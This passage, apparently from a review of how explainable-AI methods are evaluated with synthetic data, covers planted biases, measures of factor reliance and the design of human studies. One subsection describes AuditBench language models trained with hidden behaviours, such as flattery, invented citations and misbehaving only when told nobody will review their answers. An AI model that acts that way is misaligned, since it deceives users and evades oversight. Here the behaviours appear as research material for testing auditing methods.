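Planting a second predictive bias can lower the network's average penalty without raising its accuracy. Suppose colour and rotation are each right for 80% of the ambiguous animals, independently of each other. When they agree, the network can predict with fairly high confidence, but when they disagree, it can do no better than chance, so its accuracy with both is still 80%. Using both lowers the average penalty on the ambiguous animals from 0.50 to 0.37, so training still favours a network that does so. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the second bias was useless.

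These calculations assume that every factor is equally easy for the network to detect. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) provide evidence against this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They put small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The cue was correlated with the type of clothing at a strength of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, where 0.1 would be chance. They then tested a network on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue. With the square, the network did better on the cue than on the clothing even at the lowest strength. With backgrounds and tints, it mostly did better on the clothing at that strength, and did better on the cue only as the correlation grew.

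In principle the clothing always determined the class here, so all three cues were non-predictive. The network used them anyway, presumably because a coloured square is much easier to recognise than a shirt on a busy background. The formula therefore indicates how much a bias could help an ideal classifier, but it is a poor guide to what a particular network will learn.

### Requirements for a study with people

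Lay participants have to learn the task within minutes, which is easy with only two classes. Two4Two's pictures are also simple enough that researchers can train a network on free cloud computing, which makes it practical to try several versions of a bias.

The data should allow several biases at once and include irrelevant factors. If only one factor varied, participants could name it without learning anything about the network. The irrelevant factors also make it possible to identify participants who call every factor relevant.

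None of the biases should stand out, or participants will find them without an explanation. How noticeable a bias is depends on how it looks as well as on its statistics, since a change from red to blue may be more striking than one from cubes to rounded cubes. Schuessler and colleagues tested whether people could find the biases in an earlier dataset, which had biases in colour and rotation. Of 30 participants, 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. The participants saw images sorted by the network's score, so the test doesn't show how visible the biases were in the raw training data. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of biases might have changed the results of their study.

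The last requirement is that the factors challenge existing kinds of explanation. Colour and block shape are difficult for heatmaps because they occupy the same pixels. The relevant feature of the legs is their position relative to the spine, and a method that scores small patches of the image one at a time can't express a relation between distant parts.

One could object that this is unfair to heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues reply that both difficulties are common in real images. In photographs of faces, for example, features that indicate race and gender overlap in space, and recognising a pose requires comparing distant parts of the body. The reply justifies including such factors, but a dataset containing only such factors provides little evidence about how heatmaps would do with a bias confined to its own part of the image, such as a logo in a corner. A fair comparison between kinds of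 explanation would need at least one bias of that sort.

### Generators that plant a cue

The simplest way to plant a bias is to take real images and add a tag, a stripe or a blur to those of one class. This keeps the realism of photographs, and the researcher knows exactly what was added. But the researcher can't control the rest of the picture, which may contain other cues that correlate with the class. The clothing images of Dembinsky and colleagues use the same idea with more control, because the researchers choose the background as well as the cue.

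Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, consists of scenes with objects pasted into them. It combines 10 types of object with 10 types of scene, with 1,000 images for each pair. Every image has an object label and a scene label, so a researcher can use the same images to train one network that should use the object and another that should not.

Yang and Kim also made versions in which a dog appears in every image of some scene types and in none of the others. The dog identifies the class if only bamboo forests have dogs, and carries no information if all ten scene types have them. The researchers expected the dog's importance to fall gradually as more scene types had dogs, and tested this by removing the dogs from the bamboo forests. With dogs in one scene type, accuracy was 97% on images with the dog and 78% without it. Accuracy without the dog stayed between 75% and 81% for up to six scene types,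 then jumped to 93% at seven and remained there. The dog's importance therefore fell abruptly rather than gradually in this experiment, though with only one network per version, some of the pattern could be chance.

Biases can also be planted in tabular data. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) generates simulated loan applications from two demographic groups, injects chosen biases into the process, and trains classifiers on the resulting data to predict loan decisions. It studies how biased data lead to unfair predictions. In a study of explanations, participants would bring their own views about who gets refused a loan, a problem that invented animals avoid.

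### Generators that remove bias

Many generators are designed to exclude biases. Their creators want to know in advance which pixels are relevant, so they remove every correlation that might lead the network to use other pixels.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions about them, such as what colour an object is. For 39,761 simple questions, exactly one object matters, and a good heatmap should highlight it. Another 100,000 questions involve comparing, counting or relating objects. The test is demanding for heatmaps because the same picture needs a different heatmap for each question. But a participant can tell from the question which object matters, so they have nothing to discover about the network.

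The geometric shape images that Domeniconi and colleagues published in 2026 follow the same principle. All six classes appear on backgrounds from the same *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and the test backgrounds differ from those used in training. Networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the researchers infer from this that the networks classify the images by shape alone.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) shows that removing bias can be harder than it appears. Its networks distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped figures made of four squares, on 64 × 64 images with noise or photographs in the background. The researchers can set how strongly the figure stands out and how the class depends on it. In one version, every image contains both figures, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether both were treated the same way. The network needs both figures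 because neither alone gives any information about the class.

In another version, the background noise is smooth, so neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together. A pixel beside the figure contains no information about the class on its own, but a network can use it to estimate the noise within the figure and subtract it. Clark and colleagues call such a pixel a suppressor and count it as an error if an explanation marks the pixel as important. But if the network relies on the pixel, a study with people should include it in the answer key.

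A similar issue arises with the tables in XAI-Bench, where Liu and colleagues choose the distribution of the columns separately from the function that turns them into labels. They can increase the correlation between columns, and if two columns are strongly correlated, a network may use either one, even if only one appears in the function.

### Generators that build objects from parts

A researcher can remove a part from a bird made of separate parts and see how the network's output changes. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which allow 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these as species. A network trained only on complete birds would normally react unpredictably to one without a beak. The researchers therefore included birds with missing parts in the training data and labelled each with every species that fitted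 the remaining parts.

The parts define the species here, so none of them is a bias. One human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, so the task is solvable, but learning 50 species would take lay participants far longer than learning Peeky and Stretchy. A researcher could shorten the learning by using only two species, and plant a bias by correlating, say, the background objects with one of them.

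In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extend the approach to other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 species because some differed only in colour. They also trace each silhouette's outline and record its distance from a central point, which produces a curve with up to 1,251 values. In a third version, the network classifies rows of three numbers, and the researchers lower one number by a single step and measure the effect. They compare explanations with these measured effects and deliberately leave out human participants.

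*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical image generator that is the closest to Two4Two in the control it offers. It draws abstract grey shapes that resemble lung nodules, small growths that radiologists assess for cancer. The researcher sets six attributes (roundness, spikes, edge sharpness, size, brightness and the presence of an internal structure) and writes the rule that turns them into a class from 1 to 5. By keeping the random seed fixed, the researcher can change one attribute and leave the rest of the image as it was.

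The rule can be complicated. In the published version, an oval outline raises the score of a nodule without an internal structure and lowers the score of a nodule with one. The networks that Gallée and colleagues tested learned this relation only for nodules without the structure. Asking participants whether roundness is "relevant" would also be awkward, because the answer would not show that its effect reverses. With a simpler rule and two classes, however, the nodules could be used in a study with lay people, who are unlikely to have firm ideas about them.

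The last column of this comparison is a judgement based on each design:

| Source | Data | What the researcher controls | Use with lay participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Two block animals | Each factor's distribution, by class and legs' position | Designed for it |
| Yang and Kim | Objects pasted on scenes | Which scenes contain which objects | Pasted objects attract suspicion |
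| Dembinsky and colleagues | Clothing on photographs | Type and strength of an added cue | Possible, but a corner square is easy to spot |
| Inácio and colleagues | Simulated loan applications | Biases between two groups | Prior beliefs interfere |
| Arras and colleagues | 3D shapes with questions | Objects and questions | No bias to discover |
| Domeniconi and colleagues | Shapes on busy drawings | Shape, colour, size and place | No bias to discover |
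| Clark and colleagues | T and L figures in noise | Signal strength, class rule, background | Figures can be too faint to see |
| Liu and colleagues | Tables of numbers | Distributions, correlations, label function | Columns have no everyday meaning |
| Hesse and colleagues | Birds made of parts | Parts, background, lighting, viewpoint | Too many species unless reduced |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Silhouettes, curves, tables | Removal of parts, small changes to values | Silhouettes at most |
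| Gallée and colleagues | Abstract lung nodules | Six attributes and the class rule | Promising with a simpler rule |

The generators from 2025 and 2026 in this table are used for automatic tests or research on fairness. As an exception from the same period, Baer and colleagues generated wavy lines for human participants, but they did not use a trained network. Sixt and colleagues suggest making pictures more realistic with augmented reality, which would place rendered objects in real scenes and still let the researcher control those objects.

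## Checking what the trained network relies on

A network trained on biased data may learn little of the bias. Sixt and colleagues point out that how much a network uses a factor also depends on its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights during training) and its random starting weights. The answer key therefore has to come from tests on the trained network, and it holds only for that network.

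### Same data, different networks

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared optimisers on identical training data. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, always in the same place for the same digit, so a network could classify the pictures by the digit or by the pixel. In some test pictures the pixel didn't match the digit, such as a 7 with the pixel for 6. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a long-established optimiser, ended up following the digit more often than the pixel. With Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, the network followed the pixel more often.

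SGD is not always the safer choice, though. When the researchers made the pixel bright enough, networks trained with Muon did better than SGD-trained ones at recognising digits without the pixel. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, planted a coloured patch in pictures of digits. Networks trained with Adam, another common optimiser, did better than SGD-trained ones when the patch pointed to the wrong class.

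Architecture also affects what a network relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that nonlinear models are more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and that depth increases this tendency. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights, but behaved differently in stress tests on deliberately altered inputs.

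A researcher may be able to guess which of two biases a network will prefer. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three very different architectures, each from 10 sets of initial weights, on data in which several cues identified the class equally well. The networks preferred the cues in a consistent order. But the answer key must also state whether the network uses the less preferred bias at all, which can't be determined from a ranking.

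### Three measures from pairs of images

Because the data is generated, the researcher can render an image twice, changing one factor and keeping everything else the same, and run both versions through the network. From many such pairs, the researcher can calculate three measures. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the factor in pair $i$, and $d_i$ the resulting change in the logit.

- The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes.
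- The median absolute logit change is the median of $|d_i|$. It also picks up effects too small to change the prediction.
- $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the logit changes that a straight-line fit to the factor changes accounts for:

$$R^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)(d_i - \bar d)\right]^2}{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2 \, \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the logit change is exactly a straight-line function of the factor change, and an $R^2$ of 0 means a straight line doesn't help predict the logit change.

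The invented example below has five animals. A positive logit means Stretchy and a negative one means Peeky. Each animal appears once with its bending changed and once with its colour changed, by the same amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pair | Original logit | Factor change | Logit after bending (change) | Logit after recolouring (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.6 (+0.6) | 1.0 (−1.0) |
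| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 (−1.0) | −0.2 (−0.6) |
| 3 | −1.5 | +0.2 | −2.0 (−0.5) | −1.2 (+0.3) |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.3 (+0.6) | 0.2 (+0.5) |
| 5 | 1.2 | +0.6 | 0.9 (−0.3) | 1.8 (+0.6) |

Bending and colour each flip the prediction in pairs 2 and 4, so both have a flip rate of 40%. Their logit changes also have the same five sizes (0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0), though in a different order across the pairs, so both have a median of 0.6. On these two measures, the two factors look equally important.

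$R^2$ separates them. The factor changes add up to zero, so the top of the formula is just the square of the summed products $\Delta_i d_i$. For bending, the products are −0.48, 0.40, −0.10, 0.24 and −0.18, which add up to −0.12. The two sums at the bottom are 1.36 and 1.988, so

$$R^2_{\text{bending}} = \frac{(-0.12)^2}{1.36 \times 1.988} \approx 0.005.$$

For colour, the products add up to 1.66 and the second sum at the bottom is 2.052:

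$$R^2_{\text{colour}} = \frac{1.66^2}{1.36 \times 2.052} \approx 0.99.$$

Bending changes the network's prediction as often as colour does, but in no consistent direction. A real test needs far more than five pairs. With only five, a factor with no effect on the logit would get an average $R^2$ of about 0.25 by chance.

### The values for Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt and colleagues measured ten factors this way. The last column is the answer key for their study, in which one question covered both rotation and bending.

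| Factor | Flip rate | Median logit change | $R^2$ | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |
| Rotation (pitch) | 3.5% | 0.627 | 0.000 | Irrelevant |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 | Irrelevant |
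| Horizontal position | 3.4% | 0.581 | 0.000 | Not asked |
| Vertical position | 3.0% | 0.597 | 0.007 | Not asked |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 | Irrelevant |
| Rotation (roll) | 2.3% | 0.413 | 0.001 | Irrelevant |

The legs matter most. Moving them to a new random position turns the animal into the other kind only about half the time, so even a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of around 50%. Colour comes second on all three measures, so the network learned the predictive bias.

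Bending and new backgrounds flip some predictions, probably because they make the legs slightly easier or harder for the network to detect, which raises the logit for some animals and lowers it for others. The network's internal activity fits this account. Bending changed it almost as much as moving the legs did (68.9 against 70.8 on the researchers' measure), but in a direction that has little effect on the final step. A change at 90 degrees to the direction this step uses would leave the logit unchanged. The average angle to that direction was 79.9 degrees for legs, 85.3 for colour, 88.5 for shape and 89.8 for bending.

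### Does block shape belong in the key?

Shape counts as relevant and bending doesn't, although their flip rates are nearly the same. All the published flip rates are multiples of 0.02%, which suggests 5,000 pairs per factor. If so, shape flipped 196 predictions and bending 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shape also has a smaller median logit change than bending and four other factors with no planted bias, so only $R^2$ clearly sets it apart.

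The key is therefore right if "relevant" means that a factor consistently pushes the network towards one class. That meaning is sensible for a study of bias, since a user would want to know that round blocks count towards Stretchy. But Sixt and colleagues asked participants "How relevant is <attribute> for the system?", and someone could reasonably answer that bending is relevant because it sometimes changes the prediction. They counted that answer as wrong, though they had fixed the key in their preregistration, a public plan filed before data collection, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the participants' answers.

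$R^2$ measures how consistent an effect is, so even a tiny effect can have a high $R^2$. It also assumes a linear relationship, so it can miss a real bias. If the network leaned towards Stretchy whenever an animal bent strongly to either side, the effects of bending left and right would cancel out in the fit and $R^2$ would be close to zero. This risk is greatest for bending and rotation, because their values are spread evenly around zero or run in a full circle. Plotting the average logit against each factor would be an easy way to check for such biases.

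An $R^2$ close to zero can also reflect a real effect. With 5,000 pairs, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.0002, and background colour has 0.006. The network probably does use background colour, but so little that calling it irrelevant seems fair. A yes-or-no answer key needs a cut-off, and it is best to choose it before the study, explain to participants what "relevant" means, and report the results both with and without a borderline factor such as shape.

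### The spurious score

Some planted signals are either present or absent, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and for these a single number can measure both the strength and the direction of the effect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for a signal $s$ that goes with class $j$ in the training data. They take images without the signal that the network does not assign to class $j$, add the signal, and count how many the network now assigns to $j$:

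$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat y(x + s) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x + s$ is the image with the signal added. Suppose that in the training data, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. If the network puts 200 untagged X-rays in older age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.90. Unlike the flip rate, the score does not include changes to any other class.

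The researchers call a network "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for any of their three signals (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background). They call it "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and every class, which means 15 scores when the classes are five age groups. A network whose highest score is 0.4 is neither, and the researchers would not use it.

The wide gap between the cut-offs makes the answer key reliable, because nobody could seriously dispute which networks depend on the tag. When the researchers also tested 200 people, wrong answers were therefore hard to blame on the key. The drawback is that such a benchmark contains only extreme cases. The colour bias in Peeky and Stretchy flips 7.1% of predictions and matters mainly when the legs are unclear, so it would almost certainly fall far below 0.85. People may well need explanations most for biases of that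 size.

### Checking implanted behaviours in language models

The same problem arises when researchers train language models to misbehave. AuditBench is a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, made for testing auditing methods. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to use its models to test a new method, and first checked whether the behaviours were really there. They preregistered two criteria:

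- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model must show it more than 50% of the time.
- The model must show it clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model it was made from. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must be above 20 percentage points.

Only 7 of the 13 models passed. They included one that invents references for claims about AI safety and one that defends the dignity of lifeless objects. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, to agree with their mistakes and to favour Russian geopolitical interests.

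The second criterion shows how much of the behaviour would occur anyway, as the factors without a planted bias do for Peeky and Stretchy. For example, a hypothetical model that flatters users in 70% of its answers would easily pass the first criterion, but if the ordinary model does so in 60%, the training has added little.

Failing doesn't prove that the training had no effect, though. Some of these behaviours are subtle by design, such as self-promotion in biased summaries, and a 50% threshold is hard for them to meet. Kane and colleagues were right to be strict because they needed clear cases. The result is still a warning for benchmarks, because an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six models may have missed the behaviour or may have had very little to find.

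The check also has to include inputs that can trigger the planted behaviour. The researchers trained five smaller models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompt designed to make the models reveal this behaviour failed to distinguish them from models without it, but none of the prompts included the trigger.

### Ground truth from the data or from the model

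Many benchmarks skip these checks and take the correct explanation from the design of the data. Domeniconi and colleagues infer from their networks' high accuracy that only the geometric shapes matter, so they count the whole shape as the correct explanation. High accuracy is a good reason to exclude the background, which carries no information about the class. It is a weaker reason to count the whole shape, because a network could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted only that corner would get a lower score.

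According to the German research centre DFKI's online catalogue of evaluation methods, the central assumption of this approach is that an accurate model also uses the intended reasons. That holds best if the data allow only one way to get the right answer, and the catalogue lists several synthetic datasets that don't meet this condition. Planting a bias deliberately violates this condition. If an explanation then doesn't match the data's ground truth, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may have learned something else. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is about this uncertainty. One way to avoid it is to explain a model simple enough to read directly, such as a logistic regression with known weights, but good results there may not carry over to a neural network.

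Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead take the ground truth from the model, by removing part of the input and measuring how the output changes. One of their classifiers, which identifies birds from their outlines, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of only 0.63. That was too low to assume that it had learned the intended rule, but they could still measure how its output changed when they removed a bird's wings.

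*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the model changes, the evaluation should not always prefer the same explanation, a principle it calls "model relativism". A ground truth fixed for each image violates this principle, because a heatmap can score well by marking the "correct" region even if the model never used that region.

Single-factor tests answer this part of the objection because they measure the trained network. A network that ignores colour gets a different answer key from one that uses it. But some of the problem returns when the researcher reduces the measurements to "relevant" and "irrelevant". Rawal and colleagues show this with simple models that add up two weighted inputs. Common scores depend only on the order or sign of the weights, so they don't distinguish weights of 0.99 and 0.01 from weights of 0.99 and 0.98.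 *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) extends the point to models that make similar predictions but weigh their inputs differently. In a study like Sixt and colleagues', a network that barely uses shape would likewise have the same answer key as one that uses shape as much as colour. Asking participants to rank the factors would recover some of the lost information.

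Another part of the objection is that a model may respond strangely to altered inputs unlike any it would normally meet, so its responses needn't reflect how it handles real ones. Rawal and colleagues tested this with ten models that secretly relied on race or sex but behaved differently on artificial inputs. Of two standard measures based on altering inputs, one failed to favour the honest explanation in three of the ten cases and the other in seven.

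Rendered images reduce this risk but don't remove it. Background and bending are independent of the class in the training data, so changing either one produces an image as typical as the original. But most clear Peekies have cubic blocks, so giving one round blocks produces an animal that was rare in the training data. The value for shape therefore depends partly on how the network handles unusual animals. Hesse and colleagues dealt with this problem for birds with missing parts by including such birds in the training data. That wouldn't work here, because adding enough round Peekies would remove the bias the researcher wanted to plant.

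Rawal and colleagues propose a method that avoids altered inputs. It tests how well the model's outputs can be predicted from only the features that an explanation identifies as important, using similar examples in the existing data. This method is poorly suited to planted biases. Block shape goes with the class in most images, so it would help predict an accurate network's outputs even if the network ignored shape. Testing whether the network uses shape requires changing the shape while keeping the legs the same.

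### When factors work together

A single-factor test averages over all the other factors, which can hide where a factor matters. In the training data, colour helps only when the legs are ambiguous. A flip rate of 7.1% could come from a network that uses colour heavily in those few images, or from one that uses it slightly everywhere. The researcher can tell which by calculating the measures separately for animals with ambiguous legs and animals with clear legs. The result also affects marking, because a participant who says "colour matters only when the legs are unclear" may be describing the network more accurately than the answer key does.

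$R^2$ can also miss factors entirely when the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose a network answers "Stretchy" for animals that are red and round or blue and cubic, and "Peeky" for the rest, with logits of +2 and −2. Changing a round animal from blue to red raises the logit by 4, and the same change to a cubic animal lowers it by 4. Every change of colour flips the prediction, but the increases and decreases cancel out, so $R^2$ is zero. The same is true of shape. A key based on $R^2$ would mark both factors irrelevant, although they are the only ones the network uses.

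To detect this, the researcher can render four versions of each animal and calculate

$$I = f(\text{red, round}) - f(\text{blue, round}) - f(\text{red, cubic}) + f(\text{blue, cubic}),$$

where $f$ is the logit. If the two effects simply add up, $I$ is zero. In the example it is 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. Ten factors make 45 possible pairs, which is manageable with a generator.

Such an extreme case is probably rare when a simpler cue is available. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network trained on a task of this form, where the class depends on whether two inputs differ and a simpler feature is spuriously correlated with the class. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the simpler feature always comes to dominate. Milder versions are more plausible, such as the lung nodule example, where roundness raises the score for some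 nodules and lowers it for others.

These tests cover only the factors the researcher thought of. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, the networks perfectly classified data of the kind they had trained on, but none of the three known cues could fully account for this, so they were probably using another cue that nobody had labelled. In rendered animals, such a cue might be a shadow or the area the body covers. A participant who correctly noticed that the network relied on it would get no credit.

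## Setting the baseline and running the study with people

After settling the answer key, the researcher chooses a baseline to compare the explanation with. Schuessler and colleagues note that many machine learning studies only demonstrate a method on people, without comparing it with anything. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018), studies that do make a comparison usually use a group that gets no explanation. For Peeky and Stretchy, a group that saw nothing would have to answer from the tutorial alone. Almost any display of animals would lead to better answers than that, because people can look for patterns in the animals themselves.

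### The logit-sorted grid

Sixt and colleagues used a grid of 50 animals sorted by logit as the baseline. Each of its five columns covers 20% of the logit values, and the middle one is labelled "unsure". Viewers can look down a column to see what its animals share and along a row to see what changes.

Anyone who can run the network can make this grid, so people should learn more from a method that takes more work. People also find real biases this way. Sixt and colleagues cite Twitter users who noticed from cropped pictures that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people. Earlier experiments suggest that people given explanations often reason mainly from the network's predictions. If only the explanation group saw predictions, the researcher would credit the explanation with what people had learned from the predictions.

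Sorting the animals by logit makes the baseline stronger than splitting them into two piles labelled "Peeky" and "Stretchy", because animals with unclear legs, for which colour matters most, gather near the middle of the grid instead of being scattered among the clear cases.

The other groups also saw ten rows of five pictures. If one group had seen more pictures, nobody could have told whether the explanation or the extra pictures had helped. Matching the number of pictures didn't make the evidence equal, though, because the baseline group saw 50 different animals, while the counterfactual group saw ten animals in five versions each.

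### A control without information

The grid can't show whether people learn from what an explanation contains or just try harder because they have one. Colin and colleagues tested this with a third group, who saw heatmaps marking whatever stood out in the picture. These heatmaps contained no information about the network because the researchers computed them without it.

On the husky, leaf and fox tasks, this group's Utility scores were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, where 1 means no benefit over the baseline. Merely seeing a heatmap did not help, so the gains from real heatmaps on the first two tasks probably came from their content. Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but groups of about 30 people are limited evidence for that, especially as one of the three scores is slightly above 1.

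Uninformative controls matter even more when the study measures trust or confidence. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that highlighting random words increased people's trust in a machine's predictions, though less than a real heatmap did. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations seemed. Random heatmaps scored 4.71 out of 7, not far below the best ones at 5.37.

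Another control is to swap explanations between inputs, which keeps their style and length. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with written explanations. Accuracy was 45.0% without explanations, 47.9% with the right ones and 45.8% with swapped ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanations and to 3.90 with swapped ones.

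Sixt and colleagues had no such control. They could have shuffled the animals between the columns of the grid. Participants who saw the shuffled grid would probably still have called the legs relevant, because the tutorial had taught them that the legs distinguish the animals. Their score would measure how much people can get right without any evidence about the network. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends that studies comparing methods include both a baseline without explanations and one with, for example, random explanations. The drawback is that the study needs another group of participants.

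### Recruiting and teaching participants

Sixt and colleagues recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to have fluent English, an academic degree, and an approval rate (the share of their earlier work that researchers had accepted) of at least 90%. Anyone who had been in a pilot was excluded, since those people already knew the animals.

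Participants watched three videos, each under four minutes, about the animals, machine learning and the explanation they would use. The example explanations in the videos showed different biases from those in the study, so people could learn to read a row of counterfactuals without learning the answers. The examples were idealised, which may have left some people unprepared for the messier real explanations.

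After each video, participants read a written summary and answered multiple-choice questions. People who failed the questions could watch the video again, but a second failure ended their participation. Those who finished received a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer about the five factors. The bonus rewards careful work, although someone who guesses can expect to earn half of the maximum.

The written justifications discourage careless clicking and show how participants reasoned. Two annotators independently read the answers, looking for serious misunderstandings and text copied from one question to the next, and marked each person as "include", "unsure" or "exclude". They settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before discussion was moderate enough (kappa 0.643, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that another pair of annotators might well have removed somewhat different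 people.

Since then, chatbots have made a well-written justification weaker evidence that a participant made an effort. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, the platform Colin and colleagues used. Typical attention checks do little to catch this, because language models pass them.

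*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 study submissions. The workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, but they used it for only 1% of the submissions. At that rate, a study with 240 participants would have two or three AI-assisted responses. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so screening only the written justifications would miss some of them. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text.

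Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, statistical tests, exclusion rules and number of participants. This stops researchers from collecting data until the result looks good, or from choosing a test after seeing which one favours their method. The plan still left room for judgement, because it allowed them to exclude people for serious misunderstandings and annotators had to decide what counted as one.

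### What exclusions do to the result

In the main 2022 study, the researchers excluded and replaced 145 people who had failed a comprehension test twice, skipped a video, run out of time or withdrawn consent. After 240 others had finished, the researchers removed 48 of them because of their written answers. The final analysis included 192 of the 385 people, or about half.

The removals at the second stage were uneven:

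| Group | Finished | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-sorted grid | 80 | 71 | 11% |
| Counterfactuals | 80 | 62 | 23% |
| Concepts | 80 | 59 | 26% |

If the explanation had no influence on who was removed, differences at least this large would occur about 5% of the time (chi-squared test, p = 0.048). The more confusing explanations plausibly led more people to write confused answers.

Random assignment makes groups comparable, but removing people afterwards can undo this. Suppose the people who remain score 80% on average in both the grid and counterfactual groups, and those removed would have scored 50%. The averages for everyone who finished would then be 76.6% with the grid and 73.3% with counterfactuals, but the published comparison would show a tie. Excluding confused people therefore favours the explanation that confuses more people. The earlier exclusions could have the same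 effect, because the third video and its questions differed between groups.

To limit this problem, researchers can do most of the screening before they assign people to groups. Baer and colleagues did so and analysed all 200 people who completed the study. For Peeky and Stretchy, people could watch the videos about the animals and machine learning before assignment, and only the video about the explanation afterwards. Researchers should also report the result for everyone who finished, next to the result for those they kept.

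A badly designed check can cause uneven exclusions too. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to classify sparrows with different amounts of help from a network. They excluded 38% of participants, compared with 9% in a similar study with emails. Of the 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without help. The researchers suspect that people in this group overlooked the instructions for the checks because they were not used to finding text on the screen.

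To even out the groups, Bogani and colleagues stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 and sent the other 151 to the groups that needed more people. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400, which suggests that the change in assignment didn't affect them. But people in the unaided group were still more likely to drop out of the data.

### Costs

Sixt and colleagues spent about £5,000, including the pilots and software licences. They estimate that repeating their studies would cost £2,500 without the licences, and that testing one new method against the baseline would cost £1,400.

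Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50, because each session lasted five to eight minutes and paid $1.40. But they paid 1,150 people and used data from 723, so each usable participant cost about $2.20, or $67 for a group of 30. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a chat tool that helps people interpret explanations, paid each participant $6.10 for 15 minutes and used nearly everyone's data.

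| Study | Took part | Analysed | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues, main study | 385 | 192 | £4.50 plus up to £2 planned |
| Colin and colleagues | 1,150 | 723 | $1.40 |
| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 551 | 342 | £1.30 |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 after screening | 200 | £3.00 |
| *Explanation Navigator* | 320 | 316 | $6.10 |

Better pay may help keep participants, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show that it does. Sixt and colleagues paid well and still lost half of their participants, probably because their instructions were longer and their tests stricter.

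### One explanation per person or several

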